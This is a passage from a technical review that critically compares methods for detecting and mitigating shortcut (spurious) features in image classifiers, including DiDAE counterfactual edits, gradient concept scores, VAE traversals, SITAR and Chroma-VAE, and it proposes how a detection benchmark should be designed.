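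The counts of nine and six may be too high. When several patterns occur in the same text, the rewrite removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each one. Faulty rewrites could also inflate the drop. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the original label. If each of the other six rewrites lowered the probability by 0.5, they would produce an average drop of 0.03. But these errors should affect both networks, so they don't easily explain why the networks differ.

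The sentiment results come from a single seed, and only 13 of the 20 features occurred often enough to test. The test shows only that BERT did not depend on the particular words that the rewrites removed. The rewrites have to preserve the sentiment, so if GPT-4o replaces "terrible" with "awful", a classifier that uses negative words in general should make the same prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava expected no reliance on the tested features because sentiment words are what the task measures, but this explanation is incomplete because a successful classifier should rely on such core features.

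Unlike latent factors, written tests have a precise meaning that a program can check, but they cover only patterns that someone can express as a rule. Ravuru and Srivastava say that their method cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style. Zoom and lighting in images would be similarly hard to write as tests.

### Editing one atom and decoding the image

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, make this kind of test possible for the atoms of an image dictionary. Their Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE) adds an image decoder to a pretrained network. It edits an image as follows:

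1. A frozen encoder, such as CLIP, converts the image into a list of numbers $z$. Because the encoder never changes, an existing dictionary for it remains valid.
2. The dictionary gives a coefficient $c_k$ for every atom $v_k$.
3. The program changes one coefficient to a new value $c_k'$ and moves the code along that atom:
$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k.$$
4. A diffusion model generates an image from $z'$ and from noise that the program has recovered from the original photograph. The noise carries details that $z$ does not determine, such as pose, layout and texture, so the output is an altered version of the same photograph.

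Step 3 sets the coefficient to its lowest or highest value in a validation set. An earlier version, described in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), reversed the coefficient's sign instead. Bender and colleagues abandoned such fixed rules because the resulting step is too small for some images and takes others outside the range of the data.

Editing every atom in every image would take too long. With 6,144 atoms and 2,600 photographs, it would require about 16 million edits. DiDAE produced about 14 edited CelebA faces per second on one A100 graphics card. At that rate, the edits would take about 13 days, and larger photographs would take longer. Bender and colleagues therefore select candidates with a simpler copy of the classifier.

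The copy is a lasso regression that predicts the classifier's margin, the difference between its scores for the two classes, from the coefficients of the atoms. Only atoms with non-zero weights remain as candidates. The regression also gives a linear function $P(z)=w^\top z+b$ that approximates the margin, and an edit can change its sign only if

$$|c_k'-c_k|\ge\left|\frac{P(z)}{w^\top v_k}\right|.$$

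Suppose $P(z)=-0.6$ for a photograph, and raising an atom's coefficient by 1 raises $P$ by 0.2. The edit has to raise the coefficient by at least 3 to bring $P(z)$ to 0. If the coefficient is 0.5 and its highest value in the validation set is 4, the edit can raise it by 3.5, which is enough. Bender and colleagues call such an edit a latent flip. If the coefficient starts at 2, the edit can raise it by only 2, and the program skips that atom for that photograph.

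For every latent flip, DiDAE decodes the image and runs the real classifier on it. It counts the flip as verified if the prediction changes and encoding the new image shows that the coefficient moved in the intended direction. DiDAE then ranks the atoms by their number of verified flips.

The check on direction is weak, because even a tiny movement passes, and an unrelated change would pass about half the time. The requirement that the real classifier change its prediction is stricter. In a control experiment with artificial images, the classifier had to detect the number 128, and Bender and colleagues had planted 713 as a shortcut. Out of about 1,000 atoms, only those for 128 and 713 had any verified flips.

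### The freight car classifier

Bender and colleagues also audited a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. The classifier is a linear layer on DINOv3, a pretrained image network from Meta, while the dictionary and decoder use CLIP, so the auditor does not need a dictionary for the classifier's own network.

People often browse a dictionary by looking at its most active atoms. For these photographs, that leads to an atom automatically named "trains", which doesn't help explain the decision because both classes are parts of trains.

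Ranking the atoms by verified flips gave a different result. Only four atoms had any verified flips. An atom named "bin" came first, followed by "tracks" with 40 and then graffiti. Earlier research had reported graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars, but the rail tracks were a new finding.

The automatic names were poor guides to what the atoms represent. The edits for "bin" and for another atom, "travelling", changed the body of the car, so both atoms represent core features. The edits for "tracks" produced a central view along a track receding into the distance, often with no car in it, and the classifier labelled the empty track a freight car. Someone who read only the names might have dismissed "bin" as noise and assumed that the "tracks" edits simply added rails.

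The edited images support the claim that this view pushes the classifier towards "freight car". They are weaker evidence that tracks alone do so, because many of these edits recompose the whole scene, as Bender and colleagues acknowledge. One of the researchers also decided which atoms were spurious, so no independent reviewer judged the images.

They then trained the classifier further on images with the tracks edited but the original labels kept. Its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence that the shortcut caused errors on real photographs. Before the correction, the classifier misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car alone would raise the average by 0.9 points, more than the reported improvement.

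### Whether verified flips improve on correlation

The freight car example shows that activation is a bad way to rank atoms, but ranking by label correlation is a different method. An atom active for both kinds of train would have a low label correlation, so an auditor using that score would probably not have chosen it. Bender and colleagues do not report how "tracks" and graffiti would have ranked by label correlation.

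Bender and colleagues' second ImageNet experiment compares fireboats with lifeboats. They planted a shortcut by keeping only fireboat images in which the dictionary's water-jet atom was active and lifeboat images in which it was inactive. That atom then had the most verified flips of all 6,144. The result confirms, as they say, that the ranking can recover a planted shortcut. But the filter made the atom's activity match the label perfectly in the training images, so a simple association test would have found the shortcut too.

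The same experiment shows why decoding the edits matters. The water-jet atom had 444 latent flips, of which 109 changed the real classifier's prediction and 92 passed both checks. An atom named "hertfordshire" had the second most latent flips, 309, but only 4 passed. Ranking atoms by the linear copy alone would have greatly overstated that atom's importance.

The StylEx experiments are still the main evidence that ranking features by their effect on a classifier can work better than ranking them by association with the label. They compared the two methods on the same generators. DiDAE also depends on association early on, because the lasso chooses candidates by how well they predict the classifier's output. If two atoms are nearly identical, the lasso may drop one, and DiDAE will never edit it.

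The dictionary and the decoder also limit the method. An atom may not match anything a person can recognise, and verification cannot correct that. An edit can also change other properties, as with any generated image. Feldman and colleagues similarly note that changing one atom in a language model is rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb related properties. Far fewer latent flips persisted after decoding on ImageNet than on faces. Bender and colleagues suspect this is because the ImageNet photographs vary much more, but they have not tested this explanation.

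Auditors working with ordinary photographs can use the public dictionary and decoder without training a generator, but specialist images need more preparation. Bender and colleagues trained a decoder from scratch on about 1,000 patches of tissue images, but it was not accurate enough, so they adapted one already trained on such images.

### Using gradients instead of edited images

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, test a classifier without generating images. They use a small set of "concepts", which are directions from the classifier's activations, usually ten per class. Their method needs class labels but no annotations of the spurious attribute, and it leaves the classifier unchanged.

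To find the concepts for a class, the method cuts patches from the images that the classifier assigns to that class and records their activations in a late layer. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates each patch's activations as a sum of concept directions with no negative coefficients, so a concept can only add evidence. The patches that activate a concept most show what it represents.

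The ranking uses only misclassified images. For each one, the program calculates how the activations $a$ would have to change to reduce the classification loss $L$, and takes one step in that direction:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L,$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. It then compares the concepts that are active before and after. The score for a concept is

$$S_k=\tfrac12\big(E_k^{\text{added}}+E_k^{\text{removed}}\big).$$

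For the class "water bird", $E_k^{\text{added}}$ is the net share of missed water birds in which the step activates the concept. $E_k^{\text{removed}}$ is the net share of land birds mistaken for water birds in which the step deactivates it. The table gives an invented example.

| Concept | Active in missed water birds, before and after | Active in land birds mistaken for water birds, before and after | Score |
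|---|---|---|---|
| Sea background | 10%, 80% | 90%, 20% | 0.70 |
| Body of a water bird | 85%, 95% | 15%, 5% | 0.10 |

A missed water bird still has the body of a water bird but probably lacks the usual background, so adding the sea would correct the prediction. A land bird mistaken for a water bird probably stands in front of water, so removing the water would correct it. In both cases, a core concept should change much less than the background.

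On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 mostly represented background, which filled more than 80% of their most typical patches on average. Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 threshold partly from this comparison, so the result does not test the threshold independently. They then set the high-scoring concepts to zero when the classifier processed new images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while setting the same number of random concepts to zero gave 43.7%. This is good evidence that the classifier's reliance on the high-scoring concepts hurt its worst-group accuracy.

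They reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The random comparison gave 45.4%, but its standard error was 17.9 points, which makes the contrast less convincing. The high-scoring concepts correlated only weakly with gender, averaging 0.16, and their patches seemed to show the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over the whole face, so a method based on patches finds local signs of it instead. An auditor who looked only for a gender concept would have missed the concepts that affected the classifier.

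The score is supposed to separate spurious concepts from core ones, which takes more than measuring how much the classifier relies on each. This assumes that misclassified images still contain their core features, which may not be true if a water bird is hidden behind reeds or an image has the wrong label. The two coloured-digit datasets of Lin and colleagues show the limit of any such rule, since the colour concept would probably get the same score in both.

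The method also needs enough errors to analyse. When a classifier makes few errors, Vitry and colleagues recommend using deliberately difficult test images. Before Bender and colleagues planted the water-jet shortcut, their fireboat classifier was 99.6% to 100% accurate on 520 held-out images. It therefore made at most two errors, too few for a reliable gradient score. DiDAE can still test such a classifier because it edits images that the classifier already gets right.

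## How well the methods find known shortcuts

The most direct test of these methods is to run them on datasets with a known spurious attribute and check whether a factor for that attribute ranks near the top, as Müller and colleagues did in 2023. Much of the later evidence is indirect. Researchers make a classifier less sensitive to suspect factors and then measure its accuracy on data where the shortcut fails.

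### The 2023 detection results

For each dataset, the table lists the attribute that Müller and colleagues found and how its factor ranked on each of their two scores.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute found | Factors | Rank by MPWD | Rank by predictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit group | Colour | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| COVID-19 | Diagnosis | Patient's position | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Lemon Quality | Quality of the lemon | Zoom level | 10 | 1 | 2 |
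| ASVspoof | Genuine or synthetic speech | Silence at the start | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Bird type | Background | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 32 | 3 | 3 |

Five of these attributes were already known. The zoom level in Lemon Quality was new, as far as Müller and colleagues are aware. In ASVspoof, they used genuine recordings and the output of one speech synthesis method. Earlier work had found that the two kinds of recording differ in how long the silence at the start lasts, and that some deepfake detectors relied on this difference. The traversal showed the same pattern, with silence at the genuine end and none at the synthetic end.

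They conclude that a judge needs to look at only the three highest-scoring factors. A factor unrelated to the label would rank in the top three 9% of the time with 32 factors and 30% of the time with 10. If someone had picked the six factors in advance, all six would rank in the top three by chance about twice in a million.

Müller and colleagues picked each factor from a shortlist of high-scoring ones, so it was almost certain to rank high. They found that at least one shortlisted factor showed the known attribute. This is more likely by chance if the autoencoder spreads the attribute over several factors. If four of 32 factors showed the background, three factors drawn at random would include at least one of them 34% of the time. If two of ten factors showed the zoom level, the chance would be 53%.

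Several of the associations were also very strong. Colour matched the digit group in at least 99.5% of the Colored MNIST images, and the source of an X-ray completely determined its diagnosis. In CelebA, gender and blond hair have a correlation of only 0.31, and the gender factor ranked third on both scores. The judge examined only the top three factors, so it might not have seen the gender factor if the correlation had been slightly weaker.

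A different random seed might have done the same. Müller and colleagues say that which factor encodes the attribute varies between training runs, but that any well-tuned VAE should encode it in one of its factors. They give only one ranking per dataset, so their results don't show how often that factor stays in the top three. Six datasets is also a small sample. Even if they were selected at random and the method succeeded on all six, the true success rate could be as low as 61% at the 95% confidence level.

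The results leave out what the other high-scoring factors represented. A judge who views three factors for each of six datasets sees 18 traversals, but the table covers only six. The other 12 could show core features, meaningless mixtures or further shortcuts, such as the letter markers in the X-rays.

All six datasets contained shortcuts, so the false alarm rate could not be measured either. Even a dataset with no association at all has three highest-scoring factors, and a judge who expects a shortcut might find one in any of them.

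### The comparison with heatmaps

Müller and colleagues compared their method with heatmaps on two datasets. They trained an ordinary classifier with five convolutional layers and found the five features in its penultimate layer that contributed most to each class. For each feature, they drew heatmaps on the five images that activated it most.

For bad lemons, the heatmaps marked brown patches on the fruit. For good lemons, they mostly marked the background, which hints at the difference in zoom. On CelebA, they marked hair, foreheads and eyes, but none of the heatmaps revealed gender. Traversing the autoencoder's factor 26 did clearly change a person's gender.

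This supports the argument that traversals can display properties that heatmaps cannot. It is weaker evidence that the heatmaps missed a shortcut, because a heatmap describes a classifier and a traversal describes a dataset. If this classifier mostly used hair colour, heatmaps that marked the hair were correct. Müller and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on blond men, which would have indicated whether it relied on gender.

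### SITAR on coloured digits

A factor probably encodes a shortcut if making the classifier less sensitive to that factor restores accuracy on data where the shortcut fails. Pal and colleagues provide the most evidence of this kind with SITAR, which adds noise during training to factors that correlate with the label.

On the red and green digits, an autoencoder trained without labels produced the colour factor with a label correlation of 0.72. The autoencoder's low-scoring factors changed the digit's shape. SITAR trains the autoencoder and the classifier together, so its factors may differ.

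Pal and colleagues then varied $\beta$ while keeping the noise setting at $\alpha=1$. When $\beta$ was small, the label correlation was spread over many factors, and accuracy on the shifted test set was about 10%, which is what a classifier using only colour would score. Once $\beta$ reached 1, the correlation peaked on one colour factor, and accuracy rose towards 75%, the most that a classifier using only shape can achieve. This pattern is expected if SITAR works by finding that colour factor.

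They also varied the amount of noise at $\beta=2$. Accuracy was again about 10% without noise and levelled off at 65% to 70% as the noise increased.

Equal noise on every factor did not improve accuracy, but this control gave each factor a score of 1, so its noise was also stronger than SITAR's at the same $\alpha$. A shape factor with a label correlation of 0.1 receives ten times as much noise as it would under SITAR, which could obscure the digit. Shuffling the real scores among the factors would be a better control because it would keep the total noise the same.

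The next table gives accuracy on shifted test data for different levels of agreement between colour and label in training. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the images the first misclassified. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased classifier alongside the main one and gives more weight to images that are hard for the biased one to classify.

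| Colour agrees with label in training | Standard training | JTT | LfF | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 56.3% | 58.5% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The last row is the best evidence for SITAR. JTT and LfF both need training images in which the colour is misleading, and this row has none because agreement is perfect. SITAR still scored 70.3%, with the same settings as in the other rows. It must have distinguished colour from shape by their correlations with the label or by how the autoencoder encoded them.

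This is good evidence that label correlation finds the colour factor when colour predicts the label better than shape does, as in the last two rows.

### SITAR on photographs

For their experiments on photograph pixels, Pal and colleagues removed all rare combinations from the training data. The CelebA classifiers, for example, learned from 22,880 blond women and 66,874 non-blond men. The test sets contained all four combinations. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

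| Method | CelebA: blond (shortcut: gender) | CelebA: attractive (shortcut: smiling) | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.2% / 27.5% | 54.4% / 15.3% | 56.8% / 23.9% |
| JTT | 64.7% / 26.3% | 54.4% / 20.9% | 62.3% / 18.8% |
| LfF | 62.1% / 25.3% | 53.0% / 15.5% | 57.8% / 22.2% |
| Chroma-VAE | 82.0% / 54.4% | 66.9% / 53.1% | 70.5% / 11.2% |
| SITAR | 81.1% / 58.9% | 63.6% / 61.0% | 57.1% / 31.0% |

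SITAR has the highest worst-group accuracy in all three columns, but its 31% on Waterbirds is well below the 50% expected in every group from random guessing between the two classes. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds is also low. A classifier that always answered "land bird" would average 78% if every test image counts equally, since 4,510 of the 5,794 test images show land birds.

The Waterbirds result is therefore poor evidence that SITAR found the background shortcut. SITAR did raise worst-group accuracy by 7 points over standard training, so the noise may have made the classifier rely somewhat less on the background. Pal and colleagues attribute the weak result to the autoencoder, because a varied background is hard to disentangle from pixels.

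When bird and background always match, a factor that perfectly recorded the bird and one that perfectly recorded the background would both have a label correlation of 1. The score can then be higher for the shortcut, the background, only if the autoencoder encodes it more cleanly than the bird.

The CelebA results are more encouraging. For blond hair, SITAR more than doubled worst-group accuracy and raised average accuracy by 17 points, which random guessing could not do. The classifiers' heatmaps also shifted from the face towards the hair. These results, and the traversal in which the highest-scoring factor changed gender, suggest that the score identified a factor the classifier had been using.

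### Pretrained features and tissue images

Pal and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with features from a pretrained network and the standard training data, which includes the rare combinations. SITAR's worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%, and they say this confirms that the pixel autoencoder was the limitation.

| Waterbirds experiment | Rare combinations in training | Standard training, worst group | SITAR, worst group | Gain |
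|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | 23.9% | 31.0% | 7.2 points |
| Pretrained features | Yes | 72.6% | 87.3% | 14.7 points |

Standard training, which does not use SITAR, improved by 49 points between the two rows. The gain from SITAR doubled, but either the change of features or the change of training data could explain that. Running SITAR on pretrained features without the rare combinations would separate the two effects.

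On the standard Waterbirds data, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, 0.6 points below SITAR's. That gap amounts to about four images in the smallest test group, which has 642. On CelebA, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, but SITAR had the higher average accuracy, 92.9% against 88.0%. Pal and colleagues took the results for the other methods from earlier papers.

They also chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires someone to annotate the shortcut in those images. Training uses no such annotations, but the published accuracies depend on them. An auditor who didn't know the shortcut would have to choose the model another way and might get a worse one.

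On BAR, which contains photographs of six actions, SITAR reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 60.5% for standard training and 68.5% for JTT. If the program computed label correlations from arbitrary class numbers, some of this improvement probably did not come from finding the right factors.

The last dataset, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumours, and the shortcut is how each hospital stains and scans its tissue. The classifiers were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from the other two.

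| Method | Hospitals seen in training | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.6% | 81.6% ± 0.6 |
| JTT | 94.7% | 81.8% ± 2.5 |
| LfF | 95.4% | 80.8% ± 1.4 |
| Chroma-VAE | 82.6% | 74.5% ± 0.7 |
| SITAR | 95.4% | 83.3% ± 2.1 |

Pal and colleagues conclude that SITAR identified and suppressed the differences between hospitals. The evidence is weak, because SITAR's lead of 1.6 points over standard training is smaller than the standard deviation of its results. A traversal of a staining factor would have been more direct evidence, but they show none for this dataset.

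### Chroma-VAE in its own tests and in its competitor's

Chroma-VAE is designed to confine the shortcut to one part of the latent code, $z_1$, so that a new classifier can use the other part, $z_2$. Yang and colleagues tested it on the red and green digits, with colour agreeing with the label in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. The new classifier scored 72.5% on data like the training set and 72.4% on the shifted test set. A classifier that used $z_1$ scored 89.0% and 14.5% on the same two sets, almost the same as standard training, so $z_1$ contained the colour.

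Pal and colleagues omit Chroma-VAE from their table for coloured digits. SITAR scored 72.1% and 71.5% in the same setting, so the two methods are practically equal there.

SITAR needed a $\beta$ of at least 1, while Chroma-VAE worked about as well at 0.5 as at 1 and got worse above 1.

| β in Chroma-VAE | Data like the training set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.4% |
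| 5 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Raising $\beta$ more likely removed the digit's shape from the code than let colour leak into $z_2$, because accuracy fell towards 50% on both the shifted data and data like the training set. Leaked colour would have lowered accuracy on the shifted data but raised it on data like the training set. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that a higher $\beta$ cannot disentangle colour from shape because both correlate with the label. SITAR tolerates a low $\beta$ less well than Chroma-VAE because it depends on a single factor standing out, whereas Chroma-VAE uses the labels to push the shortcut into $z_1$.

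Yang and colleagues also tested four harder tasks. In three of them, the shortcut matched the label perfectly in training. One of these, Dominoes, joins a picture of a coat or dress (the core feature) to a handwritten 0 or 1 (the shortcut). The fourth task is to detect pneumonia in about 20,000 chest X-rays from two collections. Images from one collection were 90% negative, and those from the other were 90% positive.

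| Task | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Chroma-VAE: average | Chroma-VAE: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond | 64.2% | 29.4% | 82.0% | 54.4% |
| CelebA: attractive | 62.5% | 21.5% | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Dominoes | 50.4% | 0.6% | 78.5% | 73.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 85.0% | 10.3% | 59.9% | 57.8% |

Dominoes is the clearest success. When the decoder kept $z_1$ and received random values for $z_2$, it always drew the original digit. When it kept $z_2$ instead, it drew the original clothing with varying digits. The X-ray result is much weaker, because the worst group scored only 8 points above chance and the average fell by 25 points. Yang and colleagues think their VAE modelled X-rays too poorly to keep all the useful features.

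Pal and colleagues appear to have copied their CelebA figures for Chroma-VAE from the other paper, since the figures are identical and they report a standard deviation of exactly zero. The experimental set-ups probably differed, because standard training had a worst-group accuracy on the attractive task of 21.5% in one paper and 15.3% in the other. SITAR still gained more than Chroma-VAE when each is compared with the standard classifier in its own paper, by 46 points against 32 on the attractive task and 31 against 25 on the blond task. But if the worst group in the blond task was the 180 blond men in the test set, SITAR's lead on that task comes from about eight photographs.

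Only Pal and colleagues report the low scores for Chroma-VAE on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, and they had less reason to tune it well than its inventors, Yang and colleagues. The Waterbirds result is still plausible, because Yang and colleagues assumed that shortcuts contain little information and had themselves named that dataset's backgrounds as an exception.

### A benchmark of disentanglement in medical images

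Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways to separate a known shortcut from a diagnosis. (This is Sarah Müller, while Nicolas Müller led the 2023 detection study.) They used three datasets:

- handwritten digits, labelled 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, with the thickness of the strokes as the shortcut;
- chest X-rays, labelled for fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut;
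- scans of the retina, labelled for deposits called drusen, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut.

The label and the shortcut matched in 95% of images in each training set, but in only 5% of images in one test set. The researchers trained every method five times on different splits of the data. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

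The networks compressed each image to four numbers, two for the label and two for the shortcut. Three methods penalised statistical dependence between the two pairs. One measured it by distance correlation, one by an estimate of mutual information, and one by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions. Another method, adversarial training, removed the shortcut from a single shared code. Müller and Berens also tested rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations during training, alone and together with the other methods.

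They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict the shortcut from the two numbers meant for the label. Accuracy near 50% means that almost none of the shortcut remained in those numbers. Each cell below gives the AUROC on the reversed test set, followed by this accuracy.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88% / 80% | 46% / 85% | 74% / 84% |
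| Rebalancing | 97% / 84% | 84% / 67% | 90% / 80% |
| Distance correlation | 92% / 64% | 49% / 76% | 88% / 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98% / 52% | 85% / 54% | 98% / 55% |
| Mutual information | 98% / 48% | 85% / 52% | 97% / 53% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 97% / 98% | 77% / 60% | 93% / 96% |

Two methods, mutual information and distance correlation with rebalancing, did well on both measures. Distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes on the digits, compared with 501 for mutual information.

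In the last row, AUROC on the digits was 97% with MMD and rebalancing, yet stroke thickness could be predicted from the label's part of the code 98% of the time. A classifier can therefore perform well on shifted data even when its code has not separated the shortcut from the core feature. Good accuracy after mitigation does not by itself prove that a method such as SITAR or Chroma-VAE found a separate factor for the shortcut.

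Müller and Berens note that a network may switch to another shortcut when it can no longer use the first. A method could therefore identify a shortcut correctly and still fail to improve accuracy.

The strength of the association also affected the results. On the digits, the methods hardly improved on standard training when the match was 85% or lower. They gained about 5 to 10 points at 95%, and the best gained 25 to 30 points at 98%. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A method tested at only one strength could therefore look useless or very effective, depending on the strength chosen.

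None of these methods had to find the shortcut. All except standard training used annotations of the shortcut to reduce its influence, and none scored latent factors without them. Müller and Berens say they did not aim to identify every possible shortcut.

### A reproducibility study with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested five ways of correcting a classifier that already relies on a shortcut:

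- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits images until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, either a person or a model known to be unbiased, decides whether the true class has changed too. Edited images whose true class has not changed go into the training data with their original labels.
- P-ClArC finds a direction for the shortcut in the network's activations and removes it.
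- RR-ClArC uses the same kind of direction but trains the network to be less sensitive to it.
- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group DRO puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss.

All of these except CFKD require annotations showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran each of the four once with the true annotations and once with annotations derived from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps.

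The tests used five datasets, with shortcuts such as background brightness, the opacity of a watermark, gender and a hospital's staining colours. Four of the datasets were built as versions with only 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In these, the rarest combinations of class and shortcut each had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept the natural link between a follicle's size and its stage of growth.

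They conclude that methods based on explanations of the classifier generally outperformed Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO, and that CFKD was the most consistently effective. Bender helped develop CFKD, so a test by another group would make this ranking more convincing.

Their results on finding the shortcut are less favourable. SpRAy performed poorly on complex features and very small groups, which limits the methods that depend on its annotations. Choosing settings was also unreliable. With two validation images in a group, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. SITAR's results on pretrained features relied on worst-group validation accuracy, which would be nearly useless with so few images.

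Like the audits, CFKD edits images with a generative model and has a judge look at the results, but it doesn't rank factors by their link with the label. No method in this study scored latent factors, with or without annotations, so neither of the two 2026 comparisons tests the procedure that Müller and colleagues proposed.

### What a detection benchmark would have to measure

A proper benchmark would plant attributes in images whose core feature is also known. The attributes should vary in size, for instance from a tag of 4 by 4 pixels to a whole background, and include changes that have no location, such as brightness or zoom. They should also vary in strength, from matching the label in 60% of images to matching it in all of them. Some should predict the label better than the core feature does and others worse, because SITAR's score is most likely to fail when the attribute is the weaker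 predictor.

The benchmark also needs controls without a shortcut. In some, the attribute appears equally often in every class. The autoencoder may still learn a factor for it, but reporting that factor as a shortcut would be a false alarm. In others, the attribute is absent. The judge must be allowed to answer that none of the factors shown is spurious.

With both planted attributes and controls, researchers can compute precision and recall:

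$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct reports}}{\text{all reports}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{planted attributes reported}}{\text{all planted attributes}}.$$

Suppose ten of 20 datasets have one planted attribute each. If a judge reports eight of these attributes and six others, recall is 80% and precision is 57%. In real photographs, some of the other six might be true shortcuts that nobody knew about, like the zoom level in Lemon Quality. Computer-generated images would avoid this problem, because their makers know every property that varies with the label.

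A missed attribute can have three causes, which the benchmark should record separately. The autoencoder may not have learned a factor for the attribute, the score may have ranked that factor too low, or the judge may have failed to recognise the attribute. Since the planted attribute is known, researchers can test whether any single factor predicts it and, if one does, look up that factor's rank.

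Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds. If a method finds an attribute in eight of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 44% to 97%. If it finds the attribute in 24 of 30 runs, the interval is 61% to 92%. Testing four kinds of attribute at five strengths with ten seeds each would require training 200 autoencoders, which is feasible for models as small as those in the 2023 study.

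The judges should not know which datasets contain a planted attribute or what it is. They should describe each traversal in their own words, and other people should decide whether the description matches the attribute. Several judges should see each traversal so researchers can measure how often the judges agree.

The same judges should also try simpler methods. Separate comparisons would show them heatmaps, only ordinary photographs sorted by class, or three randomly chosen factors instead of the top three. Someone looking through photographs of good and bad lemons might notice the difference in zoom without any autoencoder, but Müller and colleagues did not test this.

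To test claims that a classifier relies on an attribute, researchers could train some classifiers on images where the planted attribute follows the label and others on the same images with the attribute assigned at random. They could then add or remove the attribute directly, measure the exact change in each classifier's output, and compare it with the change that the generative model's edit produces.
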